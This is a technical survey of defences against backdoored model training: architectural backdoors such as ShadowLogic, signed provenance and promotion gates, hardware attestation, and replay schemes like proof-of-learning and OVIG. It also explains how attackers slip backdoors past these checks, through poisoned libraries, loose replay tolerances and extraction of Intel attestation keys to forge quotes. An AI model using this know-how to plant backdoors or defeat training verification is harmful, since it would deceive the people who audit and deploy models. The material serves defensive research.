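### Backdoors in the graph itself

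The reference graph can itself be malicious. An architectural backdoor is a hidden branch in the model's design. It is present before training starts, so the signed graph can contain it and every training step can still match that graph.

Such a branch can be simple. In the article that introduced ShadowLogic, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) added a branch to ResNet that detects a bright red pixel, without retraining the model. ResNet's usual preprocessing turns pure red into about 2.25 in the red channel, −2.04 in the green and −1.80 in the blue, so the branch checks whether any pixel is above 2.15, below −2.0 and below −1.79 in those channels. If it finds one, it overrides the scores and the model outputs "tench", a kind of fish.

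They also changed YOLO, which finds objects in video, so that it stopped detecting a person whenever a cup was in view. They made Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, output a sentence of their choice in response to a secret word.

Autograd's graph would omit much of the branch added to ResNet, because comparing pixels with fixed numbers involves no weights. An exported graph would include the whole branch. If the expert has a clean copy of the design, comparing its graph with the exported one would reveal the branch immediately. But if the attacker wrote the design, the expert has to recognise the branch as malicious without that comparison.

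People often miss backdoors when they review a graph. Childress and colleagues' survey of architectural backdoors cites a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added sub-graph. It also cites an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of a backdoored model and retrained it on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. The expert's review is therefore the weakest part of the trusted-graph proposal when the attacker also designed the model, so having a second expert review the graph independently seems worthwhile.

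Automated checks can help, but each has serious gaps. According to the survey, comparing graphs takes little computation and finds obvious additions, but can miss a trigger spread over many layers or a branch that the compiler adds later. Testing with unusual inputs can confirm that a backdoor works, but works poorly when the trigger requires several conditions at once. Formal verification can prove that no small change to a given input activates a hidden branch, but doesn't yet scale to large models. For branches added during compilation or export, the survey recommends deterministic builds, which produce the same output every time, so that users can compare their compiled graph with a trusted one.

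Scanners already search public models for suspicious branches. Protect AI's Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 issues of all kinds in 51,700 models, including some possible architectural backdoors. The survey calls these "confirmed" in one passage but says elsewhere that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the branches, so it is unclear how many are real backdoors and how many are just unusual designs.

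## Signing the reference and attesting what ran

Comparing training with a reference can't correct a mistake by the expert who approved it, whether the reference is a trusted graph, an exported program or a written specification. A user therefore needs a reason to trust whoever signed the reference, and what counts as a good reason depends on who trains the model and who needs convincing.

### Honest and dishonest trainers

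A hospital might train a model on its own scans using a library that an attacker has poisoned. The hospital is an honest trainer that can record everything its machines do and has no motive to falsify the record, but it doesn't know which operations belong in the loss.

A company that reports to a regulator may be a dishonest trainer. Even if the regulator knows exactly which loss function the company promised to use, the company could train with one program and report another, because it runs the machines and keeps the records.

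*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for states that want to check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. An inspector has to verify both that a model came from the data and code its developer declared, and that the declared data and code have the properties the rules require. The hospital would pass the first check, because it declared the library and did use it. Only an examination of the library itself could reveal the backdoor.

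### Signed provenance

Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how someone made it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that organisations attach signed provenance to language models and check it automatically before a model enters a trusted system. Their record of a training run contains six kinds of claims. For a model that the hospital fine-tuned, it might look like this:

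```
Model file:       scan-model.safetensors, SHA-256 9f2c...
Data:             dataset version and hash, sampling rule
Code:             training script, configuration, commit 4be1...
Environment:      library versions, hash of the container image
Hyperparameters:  hash of optimizer, learning rate, batch size, seeds
Compute:          hash of GPU type, driver and toolchain versions
Run:              start and end times, checksum of the training log
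Signed by:        the hospital's training system
```

The record uses in-toto, an open format for statements about how software was produced. The hospital signs it with Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an identity, such as an email account or an automated build job, and logs the signature publicly. The signed statement includes the hash of the model file, so replacing the file or moving the claims to another model would cause a mismatch.

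A second set of claims, about the model's release, lists the file format, any code that comes with the model, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs when it runs. A program that Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos call a promotion gate then decides whether to allow the model, block it, or quarantine it until a person reviews it. The gate checks signatures, rejects file formats that can run code on loading, and scans packages for known problems. It can also use reports from security tools that watch for unexpected network connections, new processes or file changes.

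In the paper's one worked example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos have not yet measured how well any of this works, but their four-page position paper includes a plan to test the gate on compromised packages, malicious files from Hugging Face and backdoored models. They concede that static analysis alone can't fully detect subtle backdoors.

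### Following one tampered commit

Suppose an attacker writes a commit that adds a backdoor loss to the library the hospital uses, and the hospital has such a gate.

1. The attacker submits the commit from one stolen account and approves it from another. The project's release pipeline builds the new version and signs it.
2. The hospital's gate checks the package. The hash and the signature are correct. The scanner finds only ordinary arithmetic on tensors, and a trial run makes no network connections and changes no files. The gate allows the package.
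3. The hospital trains its model. Its system records the library version, the data and the settings, and signs the record.
4. The gate checks the finished model against this record. Everything matches, so the hospital starts using the model.

Every statement in the record is true, but the model still has a backdoor. The project signed the library after the attacker had changed it, so the signature is valid for the tampered code.

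The gate does better when the attacker tampers with the library at some other point:

| How the tampered code reaches the hospital | Does the gate stop it? |
|---|---|
| The attacker replaces the package after the project has signed it | Yes, the hash doesn't match |
| The attacker uploads a package directly, with a stolen upload token | Yes, if the gate requires a signed statement from the project's build pipeline |
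| The attacker gets the commit accepted before the build | No |
| The attacker edits the library on the hospital's machine after the gate has checked it | Only if the system hashes the files again when training starts |

Both LiteLLM attacks of 2026 fit this table. A gate that required a statement from the official pipeline would probably have rejected the March versions, but it would have accepted the October version because it came from that pipeline.

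Provenance is more useful once someone discovers the bad commit. The hospital can then search its records for all models trained with that version and withdraw them. Without such records, it might not know which models to suspect.

### Measuring the software at launch

A regulator can't rely on a record signed by a dishonest trainer, because the trainer can sign false claims. Trusted execution environments let the hardware sign instead. In current versions, the processor isolates a whole virtual machine and encrypts its memory. This is meant to stop even the computer's owner, who controls the operating system outside the virtual machine, from reading or changing what happens inside.

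Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system that attests training on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It uses Intel's version of the technology, called TDX, and works as follows:

1. The host computer starts a virtual machine from an image, a file that contains its operating system and software. Intel's TDX software hashes the image before the machine runs. This hash is the launch measurement.
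2. The virtual machine sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU and obtains a signed statement of the GPU's firmware, driver and security settings.
3. A program in the virtual machine trains the model. It hashes the dataset, the model's architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the training settings and the finished model.
4. The processor combines these hashes with the launch measurement and adds a code computed with a secret key, so that nobody can alter the result unnoticed.
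5. A separate Intel program, the quoting enclave, checks that code and signs the whole report. The signed report is called a quote.
6. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values from a trusted authority.

The quote contains no separate hash of the loss function. If the loss code is part of the image, changing it changes the launch measurement, but so does any other change to the image. The verifier can therefore tell that the image differs from the one the authority approved, but not what changed. If the library was already poisoned when the authority computed its reference value, the measurement still matches.

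A launch measurement also covers only what is in the image at launch. Many training programs install their libraries from the internet when they start, and the measurement is the same whether the downloaded library is clean or poisoned. The trainer therefore has to build the libraries into the image or have the program hash them before importing them.

Large datasets raise a different problem, because they stay on an ordinary disk that the host could alter during training. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record as the program reads it, together with its position in the dataset, and multiply the results modulo a large prime $q$:

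$$\mathrm{MSH} = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q.$$

For example, with $q = 11$ (the real system uses a 2,048-bit prime) and three records that hash to 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6. Reading the records in any other order also gives 6, so the verifier doesn't need to know how the program shuffled them. If the host returned the first record in place of the third, the hash would change. But because the hash doesn't record the order of the program's requests, a malicious data loader inside the image could carry out a pure reordering attack of the kind Shumailov and colleagues described, and only the launch measurement could expose it.

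### What attestation costs

Hashing adds little to training time. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, in about 401 minutes without hashing. Hashing added three seconds when the dataset fitted in memory, and 24 minutes, or 6%, when the program read it from disk. (The paper's figure of 5.6% is a share of the total time with hashing.) The runs with and without hashing all used a trusted execution environment, so these figures exclude the time added by the environment itself.

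Most of that cost comes from encrypting the data that GPUs exchange. In data-parallel training, each GPU works on different examples, and the GPUs then add up their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With $n$ GPUs and $k$ such additions per training step, each GPU performs

$$4k(n-1)$$

encryption and authentication operations, according to Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. A ResNet-50 image classifier on four GPUs needs 60 of them per step. The largest version of GPT-2 needs 1,704, and its training became 41.6 times slower. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger pieces reduced this to about three times. Lee and colleagues had to imitate the encryption with their own GPU programs, because NVIDIA had not released the drivers for this use.

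Newer hardware does much better. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor the NVLink connections between GPUs, while the next generation encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested that generation on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. For a 41-billion-parameter model, a training step took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without, an increase of 13%. The increase was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model, and 24% when the first model used 8-bit arithmetic. Protection did not slow the calculations on each GPU.

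Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only a single machine. GPUs normally send data for other machines straight to the network, but the protected mode blocks this, so the data has to go through the CPU. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the clusters of thousands of GPUs that train the largest models. Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave attestation of distributed training to future work.

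### Physical attacks in 2025

A quote is convincing only if the signing key stays inside the hardware. In autumn 2025, three groups of attacks showed that someone with access to the machine could get around this protection cheaply.

All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, meaning the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

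WireTap passively reads memory traffic and costs up to about \$1,000, while Battering RAM actively tampers with it and costs about \$50 (Keysight, 2025). Both work on computers with older DDR4 memory. The Battering RAM interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). Battering RAM affects both Intel's older SGX technology and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines much as TDX does.

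*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended passive reading to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers built their interposer for under \$1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker also needs a modified operating system kernel to place the target data on the memory module being observed. The attack itself takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

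The target was the key that certifies Intel quotes. To make a signature, the software picks a fresh secret number $k$ and processes it a few bits at a time, looking up each group of bits in a table in memory. The attacker records the ciphertext of every table entry as the software fills the table. Each later lookup then produces a ciphertext that the attacker recognises, which reveals the corresponding bits of $k$. The standard formula for this type of signature gives the private key as

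$$d = r^{-1}(sk - z) \bmod n,$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the two halves of the signature, $z$ is the hash of the signed message and $n$ is a public constant. One signature is enough. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.

With this key, a dishonest trainer could train a model on unprotected hardware with a modified loss, then sign a quote containing the launch measurement of an untampered image and the hash of the backdoored model. The GPU's statement wouldn't necessarily be enough to detect this. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with a statement from a different computer, while running their own work without protection.

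These attacks matter most when the trainer owns the machines, because the owner can open the case and change the kernel. They matter less to the hospital if it trains on its own computers. If it rents computers instead, it has to trust the cloud company's physical security.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem on existing processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. In response to the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) recommended an integrity mode that gives some protection against Battering RAM, and advised users to check how well a machine's owner protects it physically. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also lists physical attacks as out of scope and announces no mitigation. Cybersecurity Help's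 *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported at the time that NVIDIA had acknowledged TEE.fail and was preparing a public statement.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) likewise considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

### Software attacks in 2026

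In 2026, researchers published several attacks on AMD processors that don't require anyone to touch the machine.

- **StackWarp**, from January, lets a malicious host change the stack pointer of a protected virtual machine. The stack pointer tells a program where to find the data of the function it is running. *StackWarp* (2026) says this fully breaks the machine's integrity. The launch measurement could still be genuine, because the attacker interferes after the processor has taken it.
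- **Fabricked**, disclosed in April by researchers at ETH Zurich, exploits the way the processor sets up its memory routing during boot. Tom's Hardware reports that it gives a malicious cloud host full access to protected memory, allows forged attestation reports and works every time.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), from May, extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attacker first runs code on the chip's security processor, then exploits weak access controls to read the seed.

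Checking who has the machine is a practical countermeasure to the physical attacks. AMD and Intel each have a scheme for this. In Intel's, the owner signs a statement that a particular processor belongs to them. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for that statement. Sakurai's version works with several manufacturers' processors. The owner issues a certificate for each chip's unique number, and the verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence, which adds about five milliseconds.

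An ownership certificate helps a hospital that rents computers from a well-guarded data centre. It doesn't help a regulator that suspects the owner, because Sakurai's scheme assumes that the attacker can't physically reach the certified machines. For the certificate to be useful to the regulator, the suspected company would have to train in a data centre run by somebody the regulator trusts.

Baker and colleagues conclude that attestation by AI chips has unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. They treat it as one of six ways to check a developer's claims, alongside devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

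### Who can vouch for the loss

Even if the hardware is sound and the quote is genuine, the verifier learns only that

$$\text{model} = \text{program}(\text{data}, \text{settings}, \text{random seed}).$$

If the program adds a backdoor loss, the equation still holds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for trusted computers in general. Such a computer can certify that an output came from a particular program and input, but people may still have reason to doubt that the program does what they intended. Attestation identifies the code that ran, but somebody still has to judge whether its loss is legitimate.

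Independent review is the only usual software safeguard that addresses this question directly. A reviewer who didn't write the code reads the loss function, or the graph captured from it, and signs the exact version they read. This would have given the hospital a chance to avoid the tampered commit, since the new version would have lacked a reviewer's signature until someone looked at the change.

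One reviewer may not be enough. If a poisoned loss function were as hard to spot as the architectural backdoor that only 37% of professional reviewers noticed, three reviewers working independently would all miss it with probability $0.63^3$, or 25%. Ten would all miss it with probability 1%. Real reviewers share habits and tools, so the true chance of a miss would be higher. But a second forward pass should be easier to notice than a disguised branch, especially when reviewers can compare the graph with that of the previous version.

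Reproducible builds let people check that the package users install was built from the code that was reviewed. Because the same source code always produces the same file, several organisations can build the package separately and compare hashes. If an attacker has changed the project's build server, the package from that server will differ from everyone else's. But every builder will produce the same poisoned package if the attacker changed the source code. The hashes will also match if all the builders use the same infected compiler, such as the one Clifford and colleagues built.

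Requiring several signatures protects against stolen keys. If a release needs signatures from three organisations, an attacker who breaks into only one of them can't publish it. The organisations have to keep their keys on separate systems, or a single break-in could expose all three. If two of them sign whatever the third has signed, only one organisation has reviewed the release.

The hospital can combine these safeguards fairly easily. Reviewers sign a version of the source code, independent builders confirm the package, and the hospital checks that the package it installs has the same hash. The hospital doesn't need special hardware, because it has no reason to deceive itself about which package it ran.

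The regulator needs the same reviews and builds, plus evidence that the company used the result. The reference hash has to come from the reviewers, not the company. Many companies keep their training code secret, so the regulator would need reviewers whom the company allows to read it. The quote would then link the reviewed code to the finished model, provided nobody has extracted the key that signed the quote.

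## Replaying training steps, 2021 to 2026

A checker who has the starting weights, the batch and the settings of a training step can run the step again and compare the result with the recorded one. Replay doesn't depend on a signing key inside a processor, so the attacks on trusted hardware don't affect it. Replay also checks the numerical results, whereas the trusted computational graph covers only the structure of the calculation.

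Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, the learning rate is 0.1 and the ordinary loss has a gradient of 2. The step should bring the weight to 0.30. If a poisoned loss function adds a backdoor loss with a gradient of −0.5, the combined gradient is 1.5 and the new weight is 0.35. The checker gets 0.30, finds 0.35 in the record and knows that something is wrong, though not what. Swapping pixels inside the loss function or overwriting weights would cause a mismatch too, even though the graph stays the same. (Picking a favourable seed or a harmful order of examples would not, because the replay uses the same seed and order.)

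The checker gets 0.30 only if they run clean loss code. If they install the same poisoned library as the trainer, they also get 0.35, and the two results match.

### What proof-of-learning records and re-runs

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that trainers log a run so that someone else can replay parts of it. They had two uses in mind. The owner of a stolen model could prove who trained it, and a company that spreads training over untrusted workers could check their results. The log contains:

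- the weights, saved every $k$ steps;
- a list of the examples in each batch, with a hash of those examples;
- the settings, including the architecture, the optimizer, the learning rate and the choice of loss.

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The verifier then works through these steps:

1. Test whether the starting weights look like a sample from the random distribution the trainer claims to have used. If training started from an existing model, ask for that model's own proof.
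2. For each pass through the data, measure how far the weights moved between saved points, and pick the few largest moves.
3. Load the weights from the start of each chosen stretch, check the hashes of the data, and run the $k$ steps again.
4. Accept the stretch if the replayed weights $W'$ are close enough to the recorded weights $W$:

$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ is a distance, such as the ordinary straight-line distance, and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

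One of the test models, a small image classifier, trained for 200 passes over its data, with 390 steps in each pass. A verifier who replayed 39 consecutive steps from each pass would repeat a tenth of the training.

The test in step 1 stops a thief from claiming that stolen weights are random starting weights. It rejected that classifier's weights once they had been trained for about seven steps, and a larger model's after one step. It would not reject the patterned starting weights of Goldwasser and colleagues, which pass every efficient test.

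If a trainer logs cross-entropy as the loss but secretly adds a backdoor loss, a replay with plain cross-entropy gives different weights. The verifier notices if the difference exceeds $\delta$ and the stretch is among those replayed. Jia and colleagues chose to replay the largest moves because forged logs tend to contain sudden jumps. But the blind attack may not cause any jumps, because MGDA picks the shortest combined gradient, which can't be longer than the ordinary gradient alone. In the earlier toy example, the two lengths were about 0.71 and 5. With plain stochastic gradient descent, poisoned steps would therefore tend to be small, and a verifier who replayed only the largest moves would probably skip them. Choosing stretches at random avoids this problem.

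### Why honest replays differ

The tolerance is necessary because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic:

$$(0.1 + (-0.1)) + 0.2 \approx 0.200000003$$

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + (-0.1) \approx 0.200000018$$

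Further rounding usually hides such a difference, but it can also magnify it. Their second example adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. The total is almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so after rounding to 16 bits, one order of addition gives about 23.391 and another gives 23.375.

A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of threads. Different GPU models have different numbers of processing units, so they divide the work differently and add the pieces in a different order. Varying delays in reading memory can also change the order. Programmers can force one type of GPU to repeat its results exactly, but the same settings don't make the results match between two types.

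The differences are tiny at first and grow with every step. Jia and colleagues measured them as a share of the distance between two models trained independently from different random starts. Replaying a single step of their small classifier gave an error of about 0.1%. Replaying the whole run, with the same starting weights and batches, gave about 96%, so the replayed model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced this to 57%, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They didn't help on the larger model. A verifier who relies on a tolerance therefore has to replay short stretches from saved weights instead of comparing only the final models.

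### What the attacks showed about tolerances

The tolerance also leaves room for cheating. The published attacks on proof-of-learning are forgeries, in which someone who already has the finished model makes up a log that passes verification, with less work than real training would take. An early attack used a made-up series of saved weights so close together that every gap fell within the tolerance. It relied on a tolerance of 10% and 100 steps between saved points, and the verifier could stop it by choosing a shorter interval.

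Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found more general attacks that cost far less. All seven creators of proof-of-learning were on the team. They identified two weaknesses:

- **A fixed tolerance is too loose for some steps.** The size of the honest noise depends on the hardware, the settings and the current weights. A tolerance wide enough for the noisiest step leaves slack at the others.
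- **The largest updates don't represent the rest.** A forger who knows the selection rule can make sure that the verifier picks valid updates and never replays the invented ones.

Fang and colleagues proved that each step has a smallest tolerance that still accepts a chosen share of honest replays. Nobody knows how to calculate it, because that would require an exact description of the noise. As an interim measure they let the tolerance scale with the update. If $g$ is the recorded update and $g'$ the replayed one, the verifier accepts when

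$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \, \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this rule stopped every attack known at the time. It also limits the angle between the two updates to at most 60 degrees.

That limit is still far too loose to catch a backdoor. In the toy example, adding a fifth of the backdoor gradient changes the ordinary gradient from $(5, 0)$ to $(4.6, 0.2)$. The difference has length 0.45 and the limit is about 4.6, so the verifier accepts the step. A forger has to invent whole stretches of training, but an attacker who adds a loss term needs only a small change in the same direction at many steps.

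### Removing the tolerance

If honest replays gave the same bits, the checker could compare hashes and wouldn't need a tolerance. On identical hardware, making replays match bit for bit adds fairly little overhead for some kinds of training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, give an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. Most of it comes from the backward pass through the attention layers, in which a language model relates each token to the others. For a run that costs \$100 million, the same percentages would add \$1.6 million to \$8.2 million.

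Those figures apply when each GPU handles different examples and stores a share of the weights. Very large models often also use tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplies across GPUs and adds up the partial results. For messages above 128 megabytes, the fast method of adding these results is not deterministic, and the deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89%. How much this slows training depends on how long the GPUs spend exchanging data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a custom program to avoid the loss.

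Srivastava and colleagues made results match exactly across three different NVIDIA GPUs. Their trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after every layer. Hardware differences start in the last few bits, so rounding usually removes them. Occasionally a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds it up and another rounds it down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

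The method worked for a full training run of ResNet-50 and for fine-tuning GPT-2. It increased the trainer's time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor's by 1.3 to 1.7. The main drawback is the size of the log. For ResNet-50 it came to at least 91 megabytes per step after compression, or about 7 terabytes for the 78,200 steps of the run. Almost all of the log was unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody can yet predict which values those will be.

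If training can be reproduced exactly, the trainer can commit to the whole run with a Merkle tree, which combines the checkpoints' hashes into one short value and lets the trainer later prove that any single hash was included. To check the trainer, a suspicious auditor repeats the entire run and builds a second tree. If the two top values differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the runs differ. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge then has to re-run only the short stretch of training leading to that checkpoint.

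Replaying the training would reveal a backdoor loss that changed even one bit of a saved checkpoint, provided that at least one auditor is honest and uses clean code. This requires a complete second training run. A dishonest trainer also has some freedom in the rounding log, because the auditor copies the trainer's choice whenever a value is close to a rounding boundary. Twenty free choices per step add up to 20,000 over 1,000 steps, so there are a great many possible models, although Srivastava and colleagues consider the number limited. Their better argument is that all these models are very similar. Rounding changed the weights much less than shuffling the training data did, so a trainer is unlikely to be able to build a chosen backdoor this way, though this has not been proven impossible.

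### How many steps to check

A full second run is too expensive for most purposes, so other methods replay a random sample. If the checker replays each step with probability $p$, and the attacker has altered $k$ steps, all of them escape with probability

$$(1-p)^k.$$

At $p = 1\%$, the chance is 37% for 100 altered steps and about 0.004% for 1,000.

In a run of 78,000 steps, the constrained version of the blind attack would alter one in ten, or 7,800, and checking 1% of the steps would almost certainly catch at least one of them. If the attack was active only in the last tenth of the run, it would alter 780 steps, and the probability of missing them all would be about 0.04%. Replay also handles delayed attacks better than a unit test, because the checker uses the real weights from late in training, when the loss is already low.

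Attacks that need only a few steps, such as the one by Shumailov and colleagues that uses chosen batches, are much harder to catch. If a poisoned loss function needed only five steps, replaying a random 1% of training steps would miss it 95% of the time.

The formula holds only if every replay of an altered step exposes it. If the tolerance lets half of the altered steps through, the effective value of $p$ is 0.5%, and all 100 altered steps escape detection 61% of the time. The trainer must also commit to the record before anyone draws the sample, or it could train honestly on just the steps that the checker will replay.

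A checker can also save work within a step by testing random entries of a matrix instead of recalculating all of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use this in a proposal for zero-knowledge proofs of floating-point arithmetic. They calculate that if 1% of the entries are wrong, testing 4,605 random entries leaves a chance of about $10^{-20}$ ($0.99^{4605}$) of missing every error.

To replay a random step, a checker needs the weights from just before it. For a model with 405 billion parameters in 16-bit precision, one copy takes about 810 gigabytes, so nobody would store one for every step of a long run. Instead, the trainer saves the weights periodically, and the checker replays all the steps between one save and the next. This weakens the guarantee against an attacker who concentrates the altered steps. A thousand consecutive altered steps can fit into a single interval of 2,000 steps,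 and a checker who replays 5% of the intervals at random would miss that interval 95% of the time.

### Replicated execution

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a replay method designed specifically to detect backdoors. It suits a client who rents computing from several cloud companies and can't replay anything itself. One company, the primary server, runs the whole training in stretches of a few thousand steps. The client also sends some randomly chosen stretches to the other companies, with the same starting weights and instructions.

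The honest servers return similar but not identical models because they use different random seeds. The client therefore compares the models' behaviour, using a measure called Zest. Zest hides various parts of each reference picture, records the model's answers, and fits a simple formula that describes how much each part affects those answers. Two models are close if their formulas are similar.

With 16 servers, eight of them honest, there are 120 pairs of models, 28 of them with both models honest. The client sorts the 120 distances and finds the 28 neighbouring values with the smallest spread. These should be the honest pairs, since each malicious server has learned something different. The client then uses a statistical test to check whether enough of the primary server's distances fit this group.

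Jia and colleagues tested eight versions of known backdoor attacks on image classifiers. In 15 experiments with 16 servers each, the method correctly identified 239 of 240 servers (99.6%) as honest or malicious. It caught all 120 malicious servers, and its one error was a false alarm about an honest server. It also identified all five servers correctly in a small test with a language classifier.

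The method needs about six honest servers for reliable results, so even a low rate of checking is expensive. Each additional server that repeats a stretch of training adds the full cost of that stretch. In the paper's cost example, a run has 45 stretches, and sending one of them to 15 other servers increases the cost of training by a third. If the primary server tampers with only one stretch, the client has a 1 in 45 chance of checking it. An attacker who tampers early in training benefits less from these low odds, because the model may forget the backdoor before training ends.

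The comparison would expose a server that secretly added a loss term, as long as the change in behaviour was large enough for Zest to measure. It would not expose a poisoned library that every server had installed, because the honest servers would learn the same backdoor and form the tight group that the client is looking for. If one server instead had a clean copy, it would stand out, and the client would accuse the only company that had trained the model correctly. The paper assumes that malicious servers don't share a backdoor, and it excludes software backdoors from its scope.

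### Comparing gradients with OVIG

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, replaced the single tolerance with a more detailed one. Their method is "optimistic", meaning that it accepts a training run by default and checks only a random part of it:

1. The model's owner publishes the starting model, the data, the order of the batches, the loss function and all other settings.
2. An outside provider trains the model and saves its state every $s$ steps, a distance called the stride. It then publishes a commitment to all the saved states on a blockchain.
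3. A public random number, available only after the commitment, determines which intervals to check.
4. Each member of a committee replays these intervals from the saved starting states.
5. At the end of each interval, the member calculates two gradients on the same batch, one with the replayed weights and one with the provider's. The member then compares them entry by entry.
6. The committee decides by majority vote. If it rejects any interval, the provider loses its payment and part of a deposit.

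The comparison uses percentiles because a single distance doesn't show how the differences are spread. For example, the differences $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ both have length 2, but the first has a median of 1 and a maximum of 1, while the second has a median of 0 and a maximum of 2. OVIG sets limits for the median, the maximum and about 20 other percentiles, for both absolute and relative differences, and an interval has to stay below every limit.

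To find the limits, Su and colleagues trained models honestly and replayed the steps on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They took the largest difference for each entry and calculated the percentiles, which they multiplied by a safety factor of three for the attack tests.

The first four attacks used only nine tenths of a batch, reused an old gradient, calculated in lower precision, or slightly altered the inputs. OVIG rejected every interval that contained one of them. The average differences ranged from about 700 to 2.4 million times the limit, so these attacks were easy to detect.

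The fifth attack is the closest to a poisoned loss function. The provider adds a scaled gradient that pushes the model towards a wrong answer on chosen examples:

$$G_{adv} = G_{normal} + \lambda\, G_{target}.$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so this is the same as training on $\ell_{normal} + \lambda\, \ell_{target}$, an ordinary loss with an added term. The attacker knows the limits and picks the largest $\lambda$ that passes. The researchers also made the attacker's task easy by targeting the 100 correct predictions closest to changing.

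Without any check, the attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions of the language model Qwen3-4B, and all of those of the image classifier ResNet-152 and the text classifier BERT-large. With OVIG, $\lambda$ had to be around one millionth, and no prediction changed. The table shows the percentage of targeted predictions that the attacker could change while passing OVIG or a check in the style of proof-of-learning, which uses one limit on the distance between weights.

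| Stride | Weight distance, Qwen3-4B | Weight distance, BERT-large | Weight distance, ResNet-152 | OVIG, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

The same attack changed 64% of Qwen3-4B's targeted predictions under a check modelled on replicated execution with seven servers. This test of replicated execution is somewhat unfair, since its creators say that Zest works only for classifiers. Still, the result suggests that a measure of a model's general behaviour can miss changes to a few specific answers. Ordinary accuracy figures also failed to reveal the attack in a separate test, where the attacker changed all ten targets in ResNet-152 and accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

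Even without the safety factor, OVIG rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps when the settings stayed the same. With the safety factor, it rejected an average of 0.055% and a maximum of 1.1% when the limits were reused for different data, hardware or settings. The maximum could be a problem in practice, because a single rejected interval fails the audit. At a rate of 1.1%, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 intervals about 24% of the time, compared with 1.4% at the average rate.

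Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced the provider's storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes, a factor of 1,996. This was for a million-step fine-tuning run that updated only 25 million of the model's parameters. Su and colleagues put the additional computation at 14.3% with a five-member committee that checks 5% of the intervals. Five members who each replay 5% of the steps repeat the equivalent of a quarter of the run, so the 14.3% probably doesn't count all of their work.

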